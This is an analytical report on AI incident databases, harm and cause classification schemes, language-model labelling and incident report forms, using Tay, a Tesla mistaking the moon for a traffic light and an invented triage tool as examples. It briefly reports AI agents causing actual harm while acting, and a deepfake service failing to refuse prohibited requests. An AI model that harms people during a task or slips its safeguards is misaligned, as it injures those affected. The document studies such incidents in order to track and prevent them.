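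The databases have been slower to improve how they record causes. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page describes automatically generated labels for who or what was responsible for a risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Tay's labels were "AI", "unintentional" and "after deployment". Such labels help people sort thousands of records, but engineers cannot use them to repair a system.

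Agarwal and Nene (2025) repeated the comparison of fields with the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*. They listed 26 public fields that an incident database ought to have, and counted 18 in AIAAIC and only seven in the AI Incident Database. Neither database had a field for the incident's cause, its severity or the software version.

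This is almost the reverse of 2022, when the AI Incident Database had the most fields by far, including one for severity. AIAAIC seems to have added fields since then, as the newer list includes the developer, the system's name and its technology. But most of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted. Agarwal and Nene appear to have looked at the basic fields of every record, whereas Turri and Dzombak included the labels of CSET's first scheme. The AI Incident Database leaves such schemes to their contributors, so a record has the extra labels only if somebody has supplied them. Tay's record uses CSET's first scheme but has no entry for severity, financial cost or applicable law.

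The lack of a severity field matters to people besides engineers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that interviewees in government safety institutes, companies, civil society and universities consistently wanted to know which harms were becoming more frequent or more severe. Records must grade severity in the same way to show whether harms are becoming more severe.

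The AI Incident Database has since filled one of the gaps on the 2025 list by recording the name of the system. Tay now has its own page, *Taybot*, where readers can find the incidents that involve it. A version field would still be useful, because the Tay that went offline in March and the Tay that came back were presumably different software.

Agarwal and Nene report that nobody had updated the map since 2021 and that its underlying database had become inaccessible. It was therefore already out of date when Turri and Dzombak compared it with the others.

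### Writing the record before anything goes wrong

Details about a system's data and its history of changes are still the hardest to fill in, because editors start work after the event and often find no existing account to copy. Developers can record these details in standard documents, such as datasheets, which describe a dataset, and system cards, which describe a finished system, but they use them inconsistently. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index examined ten popular general-purpose models in 2023 and found that developers disclosed very little about their data.

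In 2022 no database connected incident records with the public registers that some governments keep of the AI systems they use, and Turri and Dzombak called for one that would. Agarwal and Nene mention the registers of the European Union, Amsterdam, Helsinki and Chile. An entry typically gives a system's purpose, inputs, outputs and techniques, and the parties responsible for it. With such a database, readers could trace a failed system back to its introduction, and officials could monitor systems more closely before they failed.

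The Dutch childcare benefits scandal illustrates what such a link could add. A register entry with the date of first use and a dated note of each later change would have helped editors decide when the incident began. The register might also have helped officials find other agencies with similar tools, since registers, unlike incident databases, include systems that have not failed yet or whose failures nobody has noticed.

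Turri repeated the proposal on 14 May 2026 at a workshop on incident management held by NIST, the American standards agency. Four years after the poster, the slides still listed linking registers to incident reports as an "opportunity", intended to trace a system's full lifecycle and monitor risks before they cause harm. Turri also suggested drawing on catalogues of controversial AI systems, which list known or potential harms, and called for a compulsory federal repository and a channel for anonymous reports.

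The proposal is sensible but has a narrow reach, because existing registers cover only the public sector and would not have included Tay or Uber's cars. Register entries are also brief. An entry that listed Tay's purpose as "conversation" would not have revealed its vulnerability, and entries become outdated if nobody updates them after a system is retrained. To produce the timelines that Turri and Dzombak want, agencies would have to log changes as they make them, which takes much more work than publishing a description once.

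### Whether an official could find the right records

Sector was one of the two subjects that all three databases covered well in 2022. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) tested how much that kind of information helps a US official who wants to protect workers. The study used the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the AI Incident Database, both as they stood on 1 August 2024.

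The OECD's monitor has a label for incidents that affect workers. A search for American incidents with this label since January 2023 returned 600 incidents with 6,744 news articles. The monitor marked 35% of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25% of all incidents in the monitor. In arts, entertainment and recreation the share was 70%, and Ledford suspects that news coverage, for instance of the Hollywood strikes, makes that sector look too prominent. The label covers both people whose jobs AI changes or replaces and the engineers who build AI, so an official interested in one group would have to read through incidents about both.

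The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers. Ledford downloaded its 721 incidents and searched the articles for seven terms, such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace". The searches matched 126 incidents, and after reading the articles Ledford judged 57 of them to be about AI's effects on labour. "Scheduling" found only six incidents, all of them relevant. "Compensation" matched 33, but only 11 were relevant, partly because the word also appears in stories about settlements with consumers. "Workplace" found the most relevant incidents, 22 of the 57, so an official who searched for only one of the seven terms would have missed more than half.

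Articles about the same event also differed, so whether an incident looked like a labour problem could depend on which one somebody read. For example, Incident 37 concerns an Amazon recruiting tool that ranked women lower. Some articles blamed sexist training data, while others presented such software as better than human judgement.

Ledford concludes that the two trackers do not make AI's risks to workers clear and reliable enough to support comprehensive policy. The evidence is strong on retrieval but weaker on policymaking, since no policymakers took part. The figure of 57 also depends on debatable choices, such as including cases in which AI copied a performer's likeness but excluding biased image searches for professions. It is probably too low, because Ledford did not read the nearly 600 incidents that matched none of the seven terms.

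Searching the databases has become easier since then. Mengesha and colleagues wrote a script in which a language model compares a precisely worded question with the records in an incident database and returns full and partial matches. An official could use such a tool to find incidents in which robots injured warehouse workers, without guessing which words journalists had used. The tool would still depend on the articles, so it might find every such incident in the database but not the reasons the robots failed.

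## Classifying causes and harms after the event

Even if a company never explains why its robot failed, outsiders can work out possible reasons and add them to the public record as labels. The AI Incident Database accepts labelling schemes from outside groups, who remain responsible for the labels. Its *List of taxonomies* lists three schemes. Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) covers why a system failed, and a scheme from CSET, the research centre at Georgetown, covers what harm followed. The MIT scheme covers some of both, and language models assign its labels.

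### Why the system failed

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed GMF for incidents whose exact causes outsiders seldom know. Its labels have three parts:

- The goal is the system's purpose, such as translation or face recognition.
- The methods and technologies are how developers built the system, for example with collaborative filtering, which recommends things that similar users liked.
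- The failure causes are the technical reasons for the harm. One is distributional bias, where the training data give a skewed picture of the situations the system meets. Another is concept drift, where the world changes after training and the patterns the system learned stop holding.

Annotators start with the system's goal, which they can usually find in the articles. They then look up earlier incidents with the same goal to see which methods other annotators identified. They use those methods and their own technical knowledge to infer how developers probably built the new system. Finally, they narrow the search to incidents that share both the goal and the method, and treat the causes in those records as candidate causes for the new incident.

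The annotator marks each label "known" when nearly certain of it, or "potential" when they have only above-average certainty. They also attach the supporting passage and a short rationale, so a later editor can follow the reasoning and upgrade or downgrade the marker.

In July 2021 a Tesla owner posted a video of the car repeatedly mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 145*, this allegedly made the car keep slowing down. The AI Incident Database lists three source reports for the event and labels from all three schemes. Business Insider reported that a second owner had filmed the same thing, so a defect in one car's camera is an unlikely explanation. An annotator who had only that article might label the incident like this:

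| Part | Possible label | Marker | Text snippet | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Autonomous driving | Known | "self-driving system" | The article states the purpose |
| Method | Image recognition with a neural network | Potential | "mistaking the moon for a traffic light" | The car confused two things that look alike |
| Failure cause | Distributional bias | Potential | "unusually yellow and low in the sky" | The training images may have included few moons like this one |
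| Failure cause | No check on distance | Potential | "hundreds of thousands of miles away" | The moon's distance should have ruled it out |

The two causes need different fixes. If the training images lacked low yellow moons, engineers could add some. If the software never checked how far away the light was, more pictures of the moon might fix this mistake, but the car could still slow down for a yellow lantern on a distant hill. The article doesn't establish which cause is right. The product is also a little unclear, since the record's title names Autopilot while Business Insider discusses Tesla's Full Self-Driving software.

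That level of uncertainty was normal when Pittaras and McGregor first tried the scheme. Researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, and gave each one an average of 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 failure causes. About 51% of the labels were only "potential", meaning they were informed guesses. Annotators nearly always know the goal, so the share was probably higher for methods and causes, at about 61% if they knew every goal.

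Annotators can also add new labels, which helps the scheme keep up with the technology. Sidhu and colleagues point out that annotators using a fixed list of methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now have to classify most incidents as "other". With an open list, however, older records may lack a label only because it didn't exist when they were annotated.

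### What harm followed

CSET's scheme starts with the harm and traces it to an AI system. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires four things before an event counts as AI harm: a harm or a reasonable chance of one, somebody or something that experienced it, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The link exists only if different behaviour by the system would have prevented the harm. By this test, a driverless metro train's crash into a wall in Delhi in 2017 was not AI harm, because staff had failed to apply the train's brakes after maintenance.

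Fairness problems can fall outside the scheme too. Hospitals used a kidney function formula that adjusted for race and underestimated the risk to Black patients, which probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people. Hoffmann and Frase exclude this case because their definition of AI doesn't cover fixed formulas.

**Tangible harm** is material, so a third party can observe it and verify it afterwards. It includes financial loss, damage to property or the environment, and physical injury, even scraped skin. **Intangible harm**, such as psychological harm or discrimination, cannot be observed directly. In Hoffmann and Frase's example, a child watches a violent video, and somebody else can see the video and the child's tears but not the psychological harm. One event can cause both kinds of harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, families lost money, and they also faced discrimination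 because the model counted a second nationality as a sign of fraud.

For tangible harm, annotators also record whether it occurred or how close it came to occurring. Suppose the Tesla slows for the moon on a motorway. If the car behind runs into it, that is a harm event. If the driver behind swerves at the last second, that is a near miss. If the road is empty, CSET calls it a harm issue, because the same mistake could plausibly hurt somebody later. The summary line of Incident 145 lists Tesla drivers as "harmed", but the record's description includes no injury or collision, so "harm issue" seems the better fit.

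### Why annotators still disagreed

CSET published the first edition of its scheme in 2021 and applied it to 100 incidents. Annotators had to estimate the overall severity of each one. According to the AI Incident Database, "minor" harm meant limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties that "occurred or nearly occurred". The rating therefore didn't distinguish property damage from political harm, or harm that happened from harm that was narrowly avoided.

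After about a year of annotating, CSET produced a second edition that broke such judgements into smaller ones:

- Annotators assess tangible and intangible harm separately.
- They answer factual questions about the setting, for instance whether physical objects were involved, whether the system was for entertainment, and whether the event was a controlled test. The answers direct attention to details that make harm more or less likely.
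- They record only three kinds of intangible harm: harmful content, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic such as race, and violations of rights or democratic norms.
- They no longer decide whether intangible harm happened or merely could have, because articles seldom contain enough detail to tell.

According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two annotators classify each incident independently. Colleagues then review the labels, and CSET checks a random selection before publication. The database has also published individual annotators' labels, so readers can look for disagreements that the final labels don't show.

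Paeth and colleagues report that the questions about setting reduced disagreement without eliminating it, though they give no figure. They attribute the remaining disagreement partly to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. For example, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball during a 2020 match. Some people who discussed the case might call that a disappointment for the fans, while others might say that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress.

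CSET could settle that argument by ruling that embarrassment never counts as harm, just as it ruled that scraped skin always does. Annotators would then agree more often, but anyone who thinks the referee was harmed would find the record no more accurate. Some disagreement is therefore worth keeping visible, especially about fairness, because discrimination is an intangible harm and Hoffmann and Frase found that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. They consider bias easier to assess than most intangible harms, though. In one of their examples, a search for a name common among Black Americans was more likely to bring up adverts for criminal record checks, a difference that a researcher can measure even if no particular person can show an injury.

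The definition of harm also changes which incidents count. The charts include 35 labels for arts, entertainment and recreation across all annotated incidents, but only 19 among those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm. The number for law enforcement falls less, from 16 to 14.

Careful labelling of this kind is slow. In August 2024, when the database had more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 188 with GMF labels and 214 with labels from CSET's second edition. The larger count equals about an eighth of the incidents the database had numbered by September 2026. In March 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* found that most entries had only basic information and the labelling schemes remained underused.

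### Labelling with language models

The MIT AI Incident Tracker is an attempt to label every incident. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version, which sent each incident to the language model Claude Sonnet twice. In the first pass, the model read all the source reports, summarised the incident, listed the harms and chose causal and domain labels. The causal labels cover cause, intent and timing, as on Tay's record. The domain labels sort incidents into seven broad areas, such as discrimination or malicious use, and then into subdomains.

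In the second pass, the model rated how severe each harm was. It received only the structured list of harms from the first pass, because Mylius had found that commentary in the articles led to wrong ratings. The tool stored a short justification for every decision and rated whether the articles contained enough information for a reliable label.

Automation clearly improves coverage. *How is AI harming us?*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, reports that the tracker had classified 1,600 incidents by November 2026, nearly the whole database. The AI Incident Database has shown MIT's intent labels on only 988 incidents, so its copy may lag behind the tracker. That could explain why Sidhu and colleagues wrote in mid-2026 that no scheme covered the full database.

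Accuracy is harder to judge. Mylius's spot checks in 2025 suggested that the severity ratings for about 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points, and a few differed by much more. In June 2026 MIT published a more careful pilot. Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently labelled ten incidents, using only the source reports and the same instructions as the software. They then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus labels, and MIT compared the labels from eight language models with these.

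For ratings with a natural order, MIT used quadratic weighted kappa. This measure squares the distance between two ratings, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one, and then compares the total with what chance would produce:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement scores 1, and the agreement expected by chance scores 0. The two people scored 0.31 on severity of harm, so their weighted disagreement was only 31% smaller than chance would produce. They scored 0.56 on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act.

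All eight models comfortably matched or beat the human score on the causal labels, and several matched or beat it on severity and the broad domains. The models initially did badly on the EU risk levels, with four scoring below zero. MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 reached the human level on every scheme. It also gave the same answer 94% of the time when it labelled an incident repeatedly, compared with 69% for the least consistent model, Haiku 4.5.

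These results are encouraging for a low-effort first pass, but they are weak evidence of how often a given label is right. With ten incidents, one changed label moves the exact-match score for domains by ten percentage points. MIT developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents it used to test them, and it plans to hold back other incidents for later checks. The comparison also favours the models. MIT scored the two people against each other before they had talked, but scored the models against the consensus, which presumably contained fewer mistakes than either person's first attempt. The two people's agreement was also only 0.31, which is a low standard for the models to match.

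The current severity scale in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a reader who sees "negligible" financial loss cannot tell whether the victims lost almost nothing or whether no one reported their losses.

The OECD's monitor also automates these choices, using a language model to label harm and severity, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor classifies an event as an incident or a hazard by the most common classification among its articles. This is a sensible way to reduce the effect of errors in reading individual articles, but two articles that copied an early press release can outweigh one that is well informed.

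### Inferring causes with fault trees

A list of failure causes does not show how they combine. If an annotator gives the moon incident two causes, a reader cannot tell whether either was enough on its own or both were needed. Engineers show this by drawing a fault tree. They put the unwanted event at the top and work down through the events that could produce it. An "or" joins events when any one of them is enough, and an "and" joins events that must all happen.

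In a fault tree for the moon incident, the top event is the car slowing unnecessarily. Three things might have to happen together: the software mistakes the moon for a yellow light, no later check rejects that conclusion, and the driver does not override the car. The first has its own branches, joined by "or", such as too few moons in the training images or a camera that distorts colours.

The tree can be useful even if nobody finds out which lower branch is right. Because the three upper events are joined by "and", preventing any one of them prevents the slowdown. A check on distance would work whether the fault lay in the training images or the camera. Engineers who know how often each event happens can also calculate the probability of the top event, multiplying the probabilities at an "and" if the events are independent. The articles about the moon don't include these frequencies.

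In *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, Mylius (2024) proposed using language models to read incident reports and infer possible causes in this way. Mylius hoped to combine the results from many past incidents, and perhaps from imagined future ones, to decide which risks to reduce first.

An engineer investigating a crash draws the tree of possible causes from the vehicle's design and rules out branches as evidence comes in. A language model with three news articles has to fill in most of the tree from general knowledge, so its tree for Incident 145 would mainly describe how any car with cameras might mistake the moon for a traffic light. That tree would be a good source of questions for Tesla and tests for other manufacturers. Counting causes across hundreds of such trees is riskier, because the most common suggested cause might just be the one the model tends to suggest.

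### Whether labels can make up for missing facts

All these methods depend on their sources, so when the sources lack a fact, a labeller can only leave it out or guess. The missing facts are also not random. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which covers 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024, acknowledges that incidents and circumstances known only inside companies and governments were missing or underrepresented. If a firm skips a safety review and nobody outside finds out, labelling will not show that skipped reviews cause incidents.

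Agreement between annotators does not solve this. In January 2017, two careful people could both have labelled Uber's red-light incident "human error", because Uber had blamed the person monitoring the car. They would have had to revise the label a month later, when internal documents about the mapping program came out. MIT's reviewers and models also worked from the same articles, so their agreement shows that they read the articles similarly.

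GMF's method could make a wrong guess look better supported over time, because annotators consult the labels of similar incidents when the articles give little detail. If annotators list "distributional bias" as a potential cause of the first few driving incidents, later annotators have a reason to choose it again. Someone who counts the labels years later may then mistake one repeated guess for independent evidence.

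The usual reply is that clearly marked guesses do no damage. Figures from a registry of incidents involving AI agents, which act through software tools, give this some support. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) left fields blank where the sources did not establish a fact, and flagged 113 of its 487 records because it was debatable whether the agent itself had acted. Among the records where the agent was judged to have acted, 33% involved actual harm. Without the flagged records, the share was 32%. Resolving all the flagged cases to make the share as low or as high as possible gave a range of 27% to 42%.

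The doubtful labels could therefore shift the result by several percentage points, but could not turn a third into two thirds. The range covers only uncertainty about the labels and does not correct for events that never became public. Kumar and colleagues also did not measure agreement between independent annotators, because their second reviewer could see the first one's labels.

Labels that record guessed causes work for some uses and fail for others. The AI Incident Database has used GMF labels in a tool called Risk Checklists, which finds past incidents involving systems like the one somebody plans to build. If a guess is wrong, it leads an engineer to run one unnecessary test, and the snippet and rationale make it easy to dismiss. In a chart of the leading causes of AI failure, the same guess counts as much as a cause investigators confirmed, unless the chart separates "known" from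 "potential" causes. These two markers are also rather coarse, since "potential" can cover anything from a fair hunch to a strong suspicion.

### When the technology works as intended

GMF does not suit incidents involving deepfakes well. Deepfakes are realistic fake videos, images or recordings of real people. Before Turkey's 2023 presidential election, for instance, people spread deepfakes and other AI-generated disinformation. An annotator could label the goal as video generation and name a likely method, but would find no technical failure to record, because the software did what its users wanted. Paeth and colleagues conclude that annotators need not apply GMF to such incidents. Harms to society from systems that work normally, such as some recommendation algorithms, can be out of scope for the same reason.

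That limit is reasonable for one scheme, but it excludes many incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has tagged 51% of reported incidents in its *AI Incident Tracker* as intentionally caused, and it reports that systems that generate video, voices or images account for around half of all reported incidents. Some of these events may also involve a technical fault, so the share outside GMF's scope is uncertain.

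CSET's scheme works better because it requires a link between the system and the harm, which can exist without a malfunction. In 2019, criminals used a deepfake to defraud a British company of several hundred thousand dollars, a tangible financial loss. Deepfake pornography does intangible harm to the reputation and mental health of the person it depicts. The labels record who suffered and how, but they do not help prevent the next case. MIT's causal labels do not help much either, since "human, intentional, after deployment" would fit both the fraud and the pornography.

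To prevent a repeat, a developer would want to know whether the service had a safeguard against depicting real people without consent, and whether it worked. If the service was supposed to refuse such requests and did not, the output matches the user's goal but violates the developer's. Whether the event counts as a technical failure then depends on whose goal the annotator records. The Tay incident similarly combined a deliberate attack with an oversight by the company.

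Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* uses the database's reports to identify six ways in which deploying AI leads to harm. With these categories, an analyst can classify a deepfake by how it causes harm, without first finding a fault in the software.

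## The OECD reporting framework and competing report forms

Outsiders who label an incident have to guess what data a company trained its model on or which safeguards it had. The people involved can answer such questions on a report form, ideally before they forget the details or delete the logs. In February 2025 the OECD published a list of 29 criteria, or items of information, for such a form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents the list as a common core that would let countries collect comparable reports while keeping their own laws and deciding for themselves how to respond.

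### From 88 candidates to 29 criteria

The OECD started from four sources: its framework for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database with its CSET and GMF labels, the OECD's portal for product recalls, and the OECD's news monitor. Their field lists total 168 entries, many of which overlap. Perset and colleagues reduced these to 88 candidate fields and sorted them into eight groups.

According to *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an article on the OECD's website, the OECD then chose criteria by relevance, frequency, and feedback from policymakers and AI experts. Ten criteria, including the country, the sector and the affected stakeholders, qualified on frequency because they appeared in at least three of the four sources. Perset and colleagues added another 19 to cover information they considered relevant that was missing from the first ten. They give no scoring method for relevance,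 so about two thirds of the list depends on the judgement of the OECD's staff and advisers.

The selection cut technical details the most. It kept only four of the 25 candidates about data and models, compared with nine of the 14 about basic facts such as the title and date. Selecting by frequency would tend to have this effect, since recall notices and news articles seldom describe training data. Perset and colleagues note that some authorities may want to ask people with privileged access for more information about causes and mitigations.

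| Group | Required | Optional | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title, description, link between the AI system and the incident, submitter, supporting material | Date of first known occurrence, country, system name and version, developer or deployer | Identify the event, check the evidence and see who is making the claim |
| Harm details | Severity, harm type | Amount of harm, unintended or wrongful use | Put the worst cases first and separate out misuse |
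| People and planet | None | Affected stakeholders, effects on human rights, OECD AI principles involved | Find incidents that affected children or workers, for example |
| Economic context | None | Industry, business function, critical infrastructure, breadth of deployment | Send the report to the right regulator and judge how far the problem could spread |
| Data and input | None | Link to the training data | Decide whether to check similar data |
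| AI model | None | Link to the model, usage rights, interaction of several AI systems | Judge whether other products could have the same fault |
| Task and output | None | Task, highest level of autonomy | Compare systems that do the same job |
| Other information | None | Actions taken, steps to reproduce the incident, anything else | Repeat the failure and copy the fix |

Several of these fields, such as the software version and the response, fill gaps that critics had found in the public databases. But only seven of the 29 criteria are required, so a report can be valid without giving the date, the place, the name of the system or the people it harmed.

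The short list of requirements makes sense because the OECD wants anybody to be able to file a report, and a patient may not know which product a hospital uses. Other organisations that adopt the framework can also require more. But a blank field does not show whether the person filing didn't know the answer, didn't bother to give it or preferred not to say. The requirement for supporting material also seems oddly strict by comparison, since a patient can usually remember the date more easily than obtain a document.

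### An invented hospital report

The following incident is invented. A hospital's emergency department uses TriageAid, a tool that reads a nurse's notes and rates how urgently each patient needs a doctor. On 3 March, the hospital installs version 3.2, which gives lower ratings to patients with short notes. Nurses tend to write shorter notes when they talk to a patient through an interpreter.

On 14 April an audit finds that the tool underrated 40 of the 400 patients who needed an interpreter and 60 of the 6,000 who didn't. One of the 40 had a burst appendix, waited five hours and ended up in intensive care. The hospital switches the tool off on 15 April, and the developer delivers a corrected version on 2 May.

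*From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a real failure in which a health care system put White patients ahead of Black patients because it used the cost of care as a measure of need. Developers and experts later reduced that bias by more than 80%.

A safety officer at the invented hospital might complete the main fields of the OECD form like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title (required) | Triage tool underrated patients who needed an interpreter |
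| Link between system and incident (required) | Direct cause; overreliance; human error |
| Submitter (required) | Hospital safety officer, user of the system |
| Supporting material (required) | Summary of the audit |
| Severity (required) | Serious incident |
| Harm type (required) | Physical; human or fundamental rights |
| First known occurrence | 3 March |
| System and version | TriageAid 3.2 |
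| Amount of harm | 100 patients underrated, one in intensive care |
| Affected stakeholders | Other: patients who needed an interpreter |
| Effects on human rights | Unequal access to urgent care |
| AI principles | Fairness; safety |
| Link to training data | Probably few notes taken through an interpreter |
| Autonomy | Low: a nurse confirms each rating |
| Actions taken | Switched the tool off on 15 April |
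| Steps to reproduce | Shorten a patient's notes and compare the ratings |

The second row is the hardest to fill in because TriageAid fits three descriptions given by Perset and colleagues. They call it overreliance when, for example, a doctor accepts a wrong treatment from a diagnostic tool, human error when a data scientist uses flawed training data, and a direct cause when the system malfunctions or produces a wrong output.

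The form allows several answers, so an honest report can include every one that applies. But the developer has a reason to tick only "overreliance", which blames the nurses, and the hospital has a reason to tick only "direct cause". An analyst's counts of these answers would therefore depend partly on who filed the reports. The form also groups "overreliance" with "intentional misuse" in one option, so the nurse who trusted TriageAid would fall into the same category as somebody who used face recognition to follow people without their consent.

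An officer can record unequal harm in four fields of the form: the harm type, the affected stakeholders, the effects on human rights and the AI principles. Only the harm type is required, and ticking "physical" alone meets that requirement. The list of stakeholders includes children, workers and trade unions, but not groups defined by sex, ethnicity, disability or language. The officer has to enter those groups under "other", where a later search may miss them.

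A bigger weakness is that the form has no field for comparing groups. The officer could split the 100 underrated patients into 40 who needed an interpreter and 60 who did not, but the second group would look worse off. The unfairness is visible only when each count is compared with its group's total, since the tool underrated 10% of patients who needed an interpreter and 1% of those who did not. The officer could put these figures in the description, but the form has no prompt for them. If the family of the patient with the burst appendix filed the report, they would describe one missed emergency, because they could not know about the other 39.

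### Four forms compared

Three other forms show what the OECD could have done differently. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, list components for compulsory reports to an authority. They drew on reporting systems in transport, health care and cybersecurity, and on twelve databases and documents about AI, none of which covered every component. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025) is a draft template for high-risk AI systems. Sidhu and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches and wrote their own template.

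| Subject | OECD | CSET (Dixon and Frase) | European Commission | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | First known occurrence | First and last known incidents, duration of harm | Start, end, detection, awareness that the event is reportable | Start, detection, end, each marked known, estimated or unknown |
| System identity | Name and version, task, autonomy | System card, model card, datasheet | EU database number, model, software version, serial and batch numbers | Model name and version, intended and actual use, configuration, safeguards |
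| Cause | Link to the incident, optional boxes for data, model, misuse and interaction | Technical factors and other factors, listed separately | Likely cause at first, root causes in the final report | Suspected factors in free text and as a list that includes "unknown" |
| Impact | Severity, harm type, amount, stakeholders | Harm type and seven severity factors | Type of serious incident, number of users affected | Who suffered and how, harm type, numbers of users and non-users, economic damage |

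The OECD form is the weakest on dates. The hospital would enter only 3 March, so a reader could not tell that the problem went unnoticed for six weeks. The forms from the European Commission and Sidhu and colleagues both have a field for the detection date, so they would show the delay.

End dates are harder to define. TriageAid stopped doing harm on 15 April, when the hospital switched it off, but the hospital had no working version until 2 May. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission does not define the end date, which could mean the day somebody fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their template uses the day the system returned to normal functioning. This definition is clear, but it would make the TriageAid incident appear to last 17 days longer than the harm did. The template also has an optional field for the model's release date, which could help readers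 connect the first errors with a new version.

The European Commission wants reports to identify the system with details that would help an authority warn other hospitals about the same product. Some of these details, such as the batch number, suit physical goods better than software. Dixon and Frase would instead require the developer's documents about the system, its model and its training data. An engineer at another company would learn more from those, particularly if the datasheet showed that the training data included hardly any notes taken through an interpreter. But the hospital probably doesn't have these documents.

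Sidhu and colleagues include fields that a hospital could fill in itself, such as how it used and configured the tool and which limitations it knew about. Their template also has a separate set of fields for each system involved. If TriageAid received its notes from speech recognition software that left out words, the hospital could describe both products and say which was the main contributor.

The forms differ most in how they handle cause. The OECD form requires everyone to choose a link between the system and the incident, but "unknown" is not an option. The patient's family would have to guess or write "unknown" under "other". Sidhu and colleagues include "unknown" as an option. They also tell reporters to describe what the system did without explaining why, and to put suspected causes in a separate field. That way, the description remains valid even if the suspected cause turns out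 to be wrong, as it did for Uber's red-light incident.

Dixon and Frase separate technical factors, such as a malfunction or changed conditions, from other factors, such as misuse and weak governance. For TriageAid, the hospital could list the effect of short notes under technical factors and the lack of a check on the ratings under other factors, without having to choose one as the main cause.

The European Commission's form has a field for the estimated number of users affected. TriageAid's users are nurses, so someone who reads the field literally could enter zero because no nurse was harmed, even though the tool underrated 100 patients. Sidhu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting users and non-users separately.

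CSET's list covers unequal harm best because it includes the "distribution of harm", meaning whether the harm fell disproportionately on a person, group or population. It also includes whether people could challenge the system's output or opt out. TriageAid's patients would have had little chance to do either if nobody had told them about the tool.

Even this list has no field for the total number of patients the tool assessed. Dixon and Frase define "exposed population size" as an estimate of the people who were adversely affected, and "frequency" as how often affected people experience harm. The OECD's "breadth of deployment" has only broad options, such as use across a company or a whole country. None of the four forms therefore has a dedicated field for the figures that showed TriageAid to be unfair, 40 out of 400 and 60 out of 6,000. A form could collect them by adding a line for each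 affected group with the number of people assessed and the number harmed.

The forms are for different people, so it would be unfair to rank them on detail alone. Anyone can use the OECD form, whereas CSET's full list is for organisations with a duty to report, and Dixon and Frase suggest a shorter version for members of the public. Developers should have to include the version number, but a patient would have no way to supply a model card. A sensible system would probably let the public report incidents on a short form, then ask the companies involved to complete a longer one.

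### Fixed categories and free text

Every form has to balance tick boxes against open questions. If the hospital could only tick boxes, its report might consist of "physical", "fairness" and "training data". An official could quickly find it among thousands of others, but an engineer would not learn about the interpreters or short notes. If the hospital could only write free text, it might write "interpreter" where another hospital wrote "language barrier", and a search for either term would miss the other report. Ledford had the same problem when searching for incidents that affected workers.

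Fixed categories also work poorly for new kinds of failure. In *AI Incident Collection*, Frase and Dixon recommend collecting both structured and unstructured data, since AI systems may behave differently in conditions that nobody tested. With a text field, the first person to notice a new kind of failure can at least describe it.

The OECD form often combines tick boxes with open questions. A hospital, for example, could tick a box to say that the training data played a part in an incident and then explain how, within a character limit. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative answers. They suggest that the question itself list factors to consider, such as the data, the model, how people used the system, and governance failures. They also want reports in a machine-readable format, so that analysts can add finer categories later.

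Language models have made free text much easier to sort, as MIT's incident tracker shows, so forms have less need for dozens of categories. But software cannot recover a version number that nobody entered. Boxes and short fields therefore make most sense for facts such as dates, versions and the number of people assessed, while the account of what happened belongs in free text.

### First notices and final reports

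On 16 April the hospital knows that TriageAid underrated some patients, but it may not know why. Wei and Heim's idea of filing a short early notice and amending it later would suit this case, since other hospitals may still be using version 3.2.

The European Commission allows for such a notice by dividing reports into initial, follow-up and final ones. The first report describes what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause. The provider, here TriageAid's developer, also gives its preliminary findings, first corrective actions, plans for further investigation and the expected date of the next report. It can leave its account of possible root causes until the final report. The provider is also asked whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and whether the assessment is still adequate, so it has to consider what the incident means for the rest of its product.

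The form ends with a statement that filing it is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. This might make companies less afraid to report early, though a lawyer could still worry about what the descriptions contain.

The OECD form has no field to mark a report as preliminary or to link it to an earlier one. Suppose the hospital first blames nurses for writing poor notes, and the developer finds a month later that the model was at fault. The hospital could send a second report, but an analyst might count it as a second incident or read only the first report.

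Sidhu and colleagues would prevent this by having the receiving body give each incident a number, which the reporter quotes in every later report. They would also limit the first report to what the reporter can reasonably know at that stage, such as the system, how people were using it, the main types of harm, rough figures and suspected causes. This design seems better for the OECD's purpose too, since an optional incident number would add almost no work for a member of the public.

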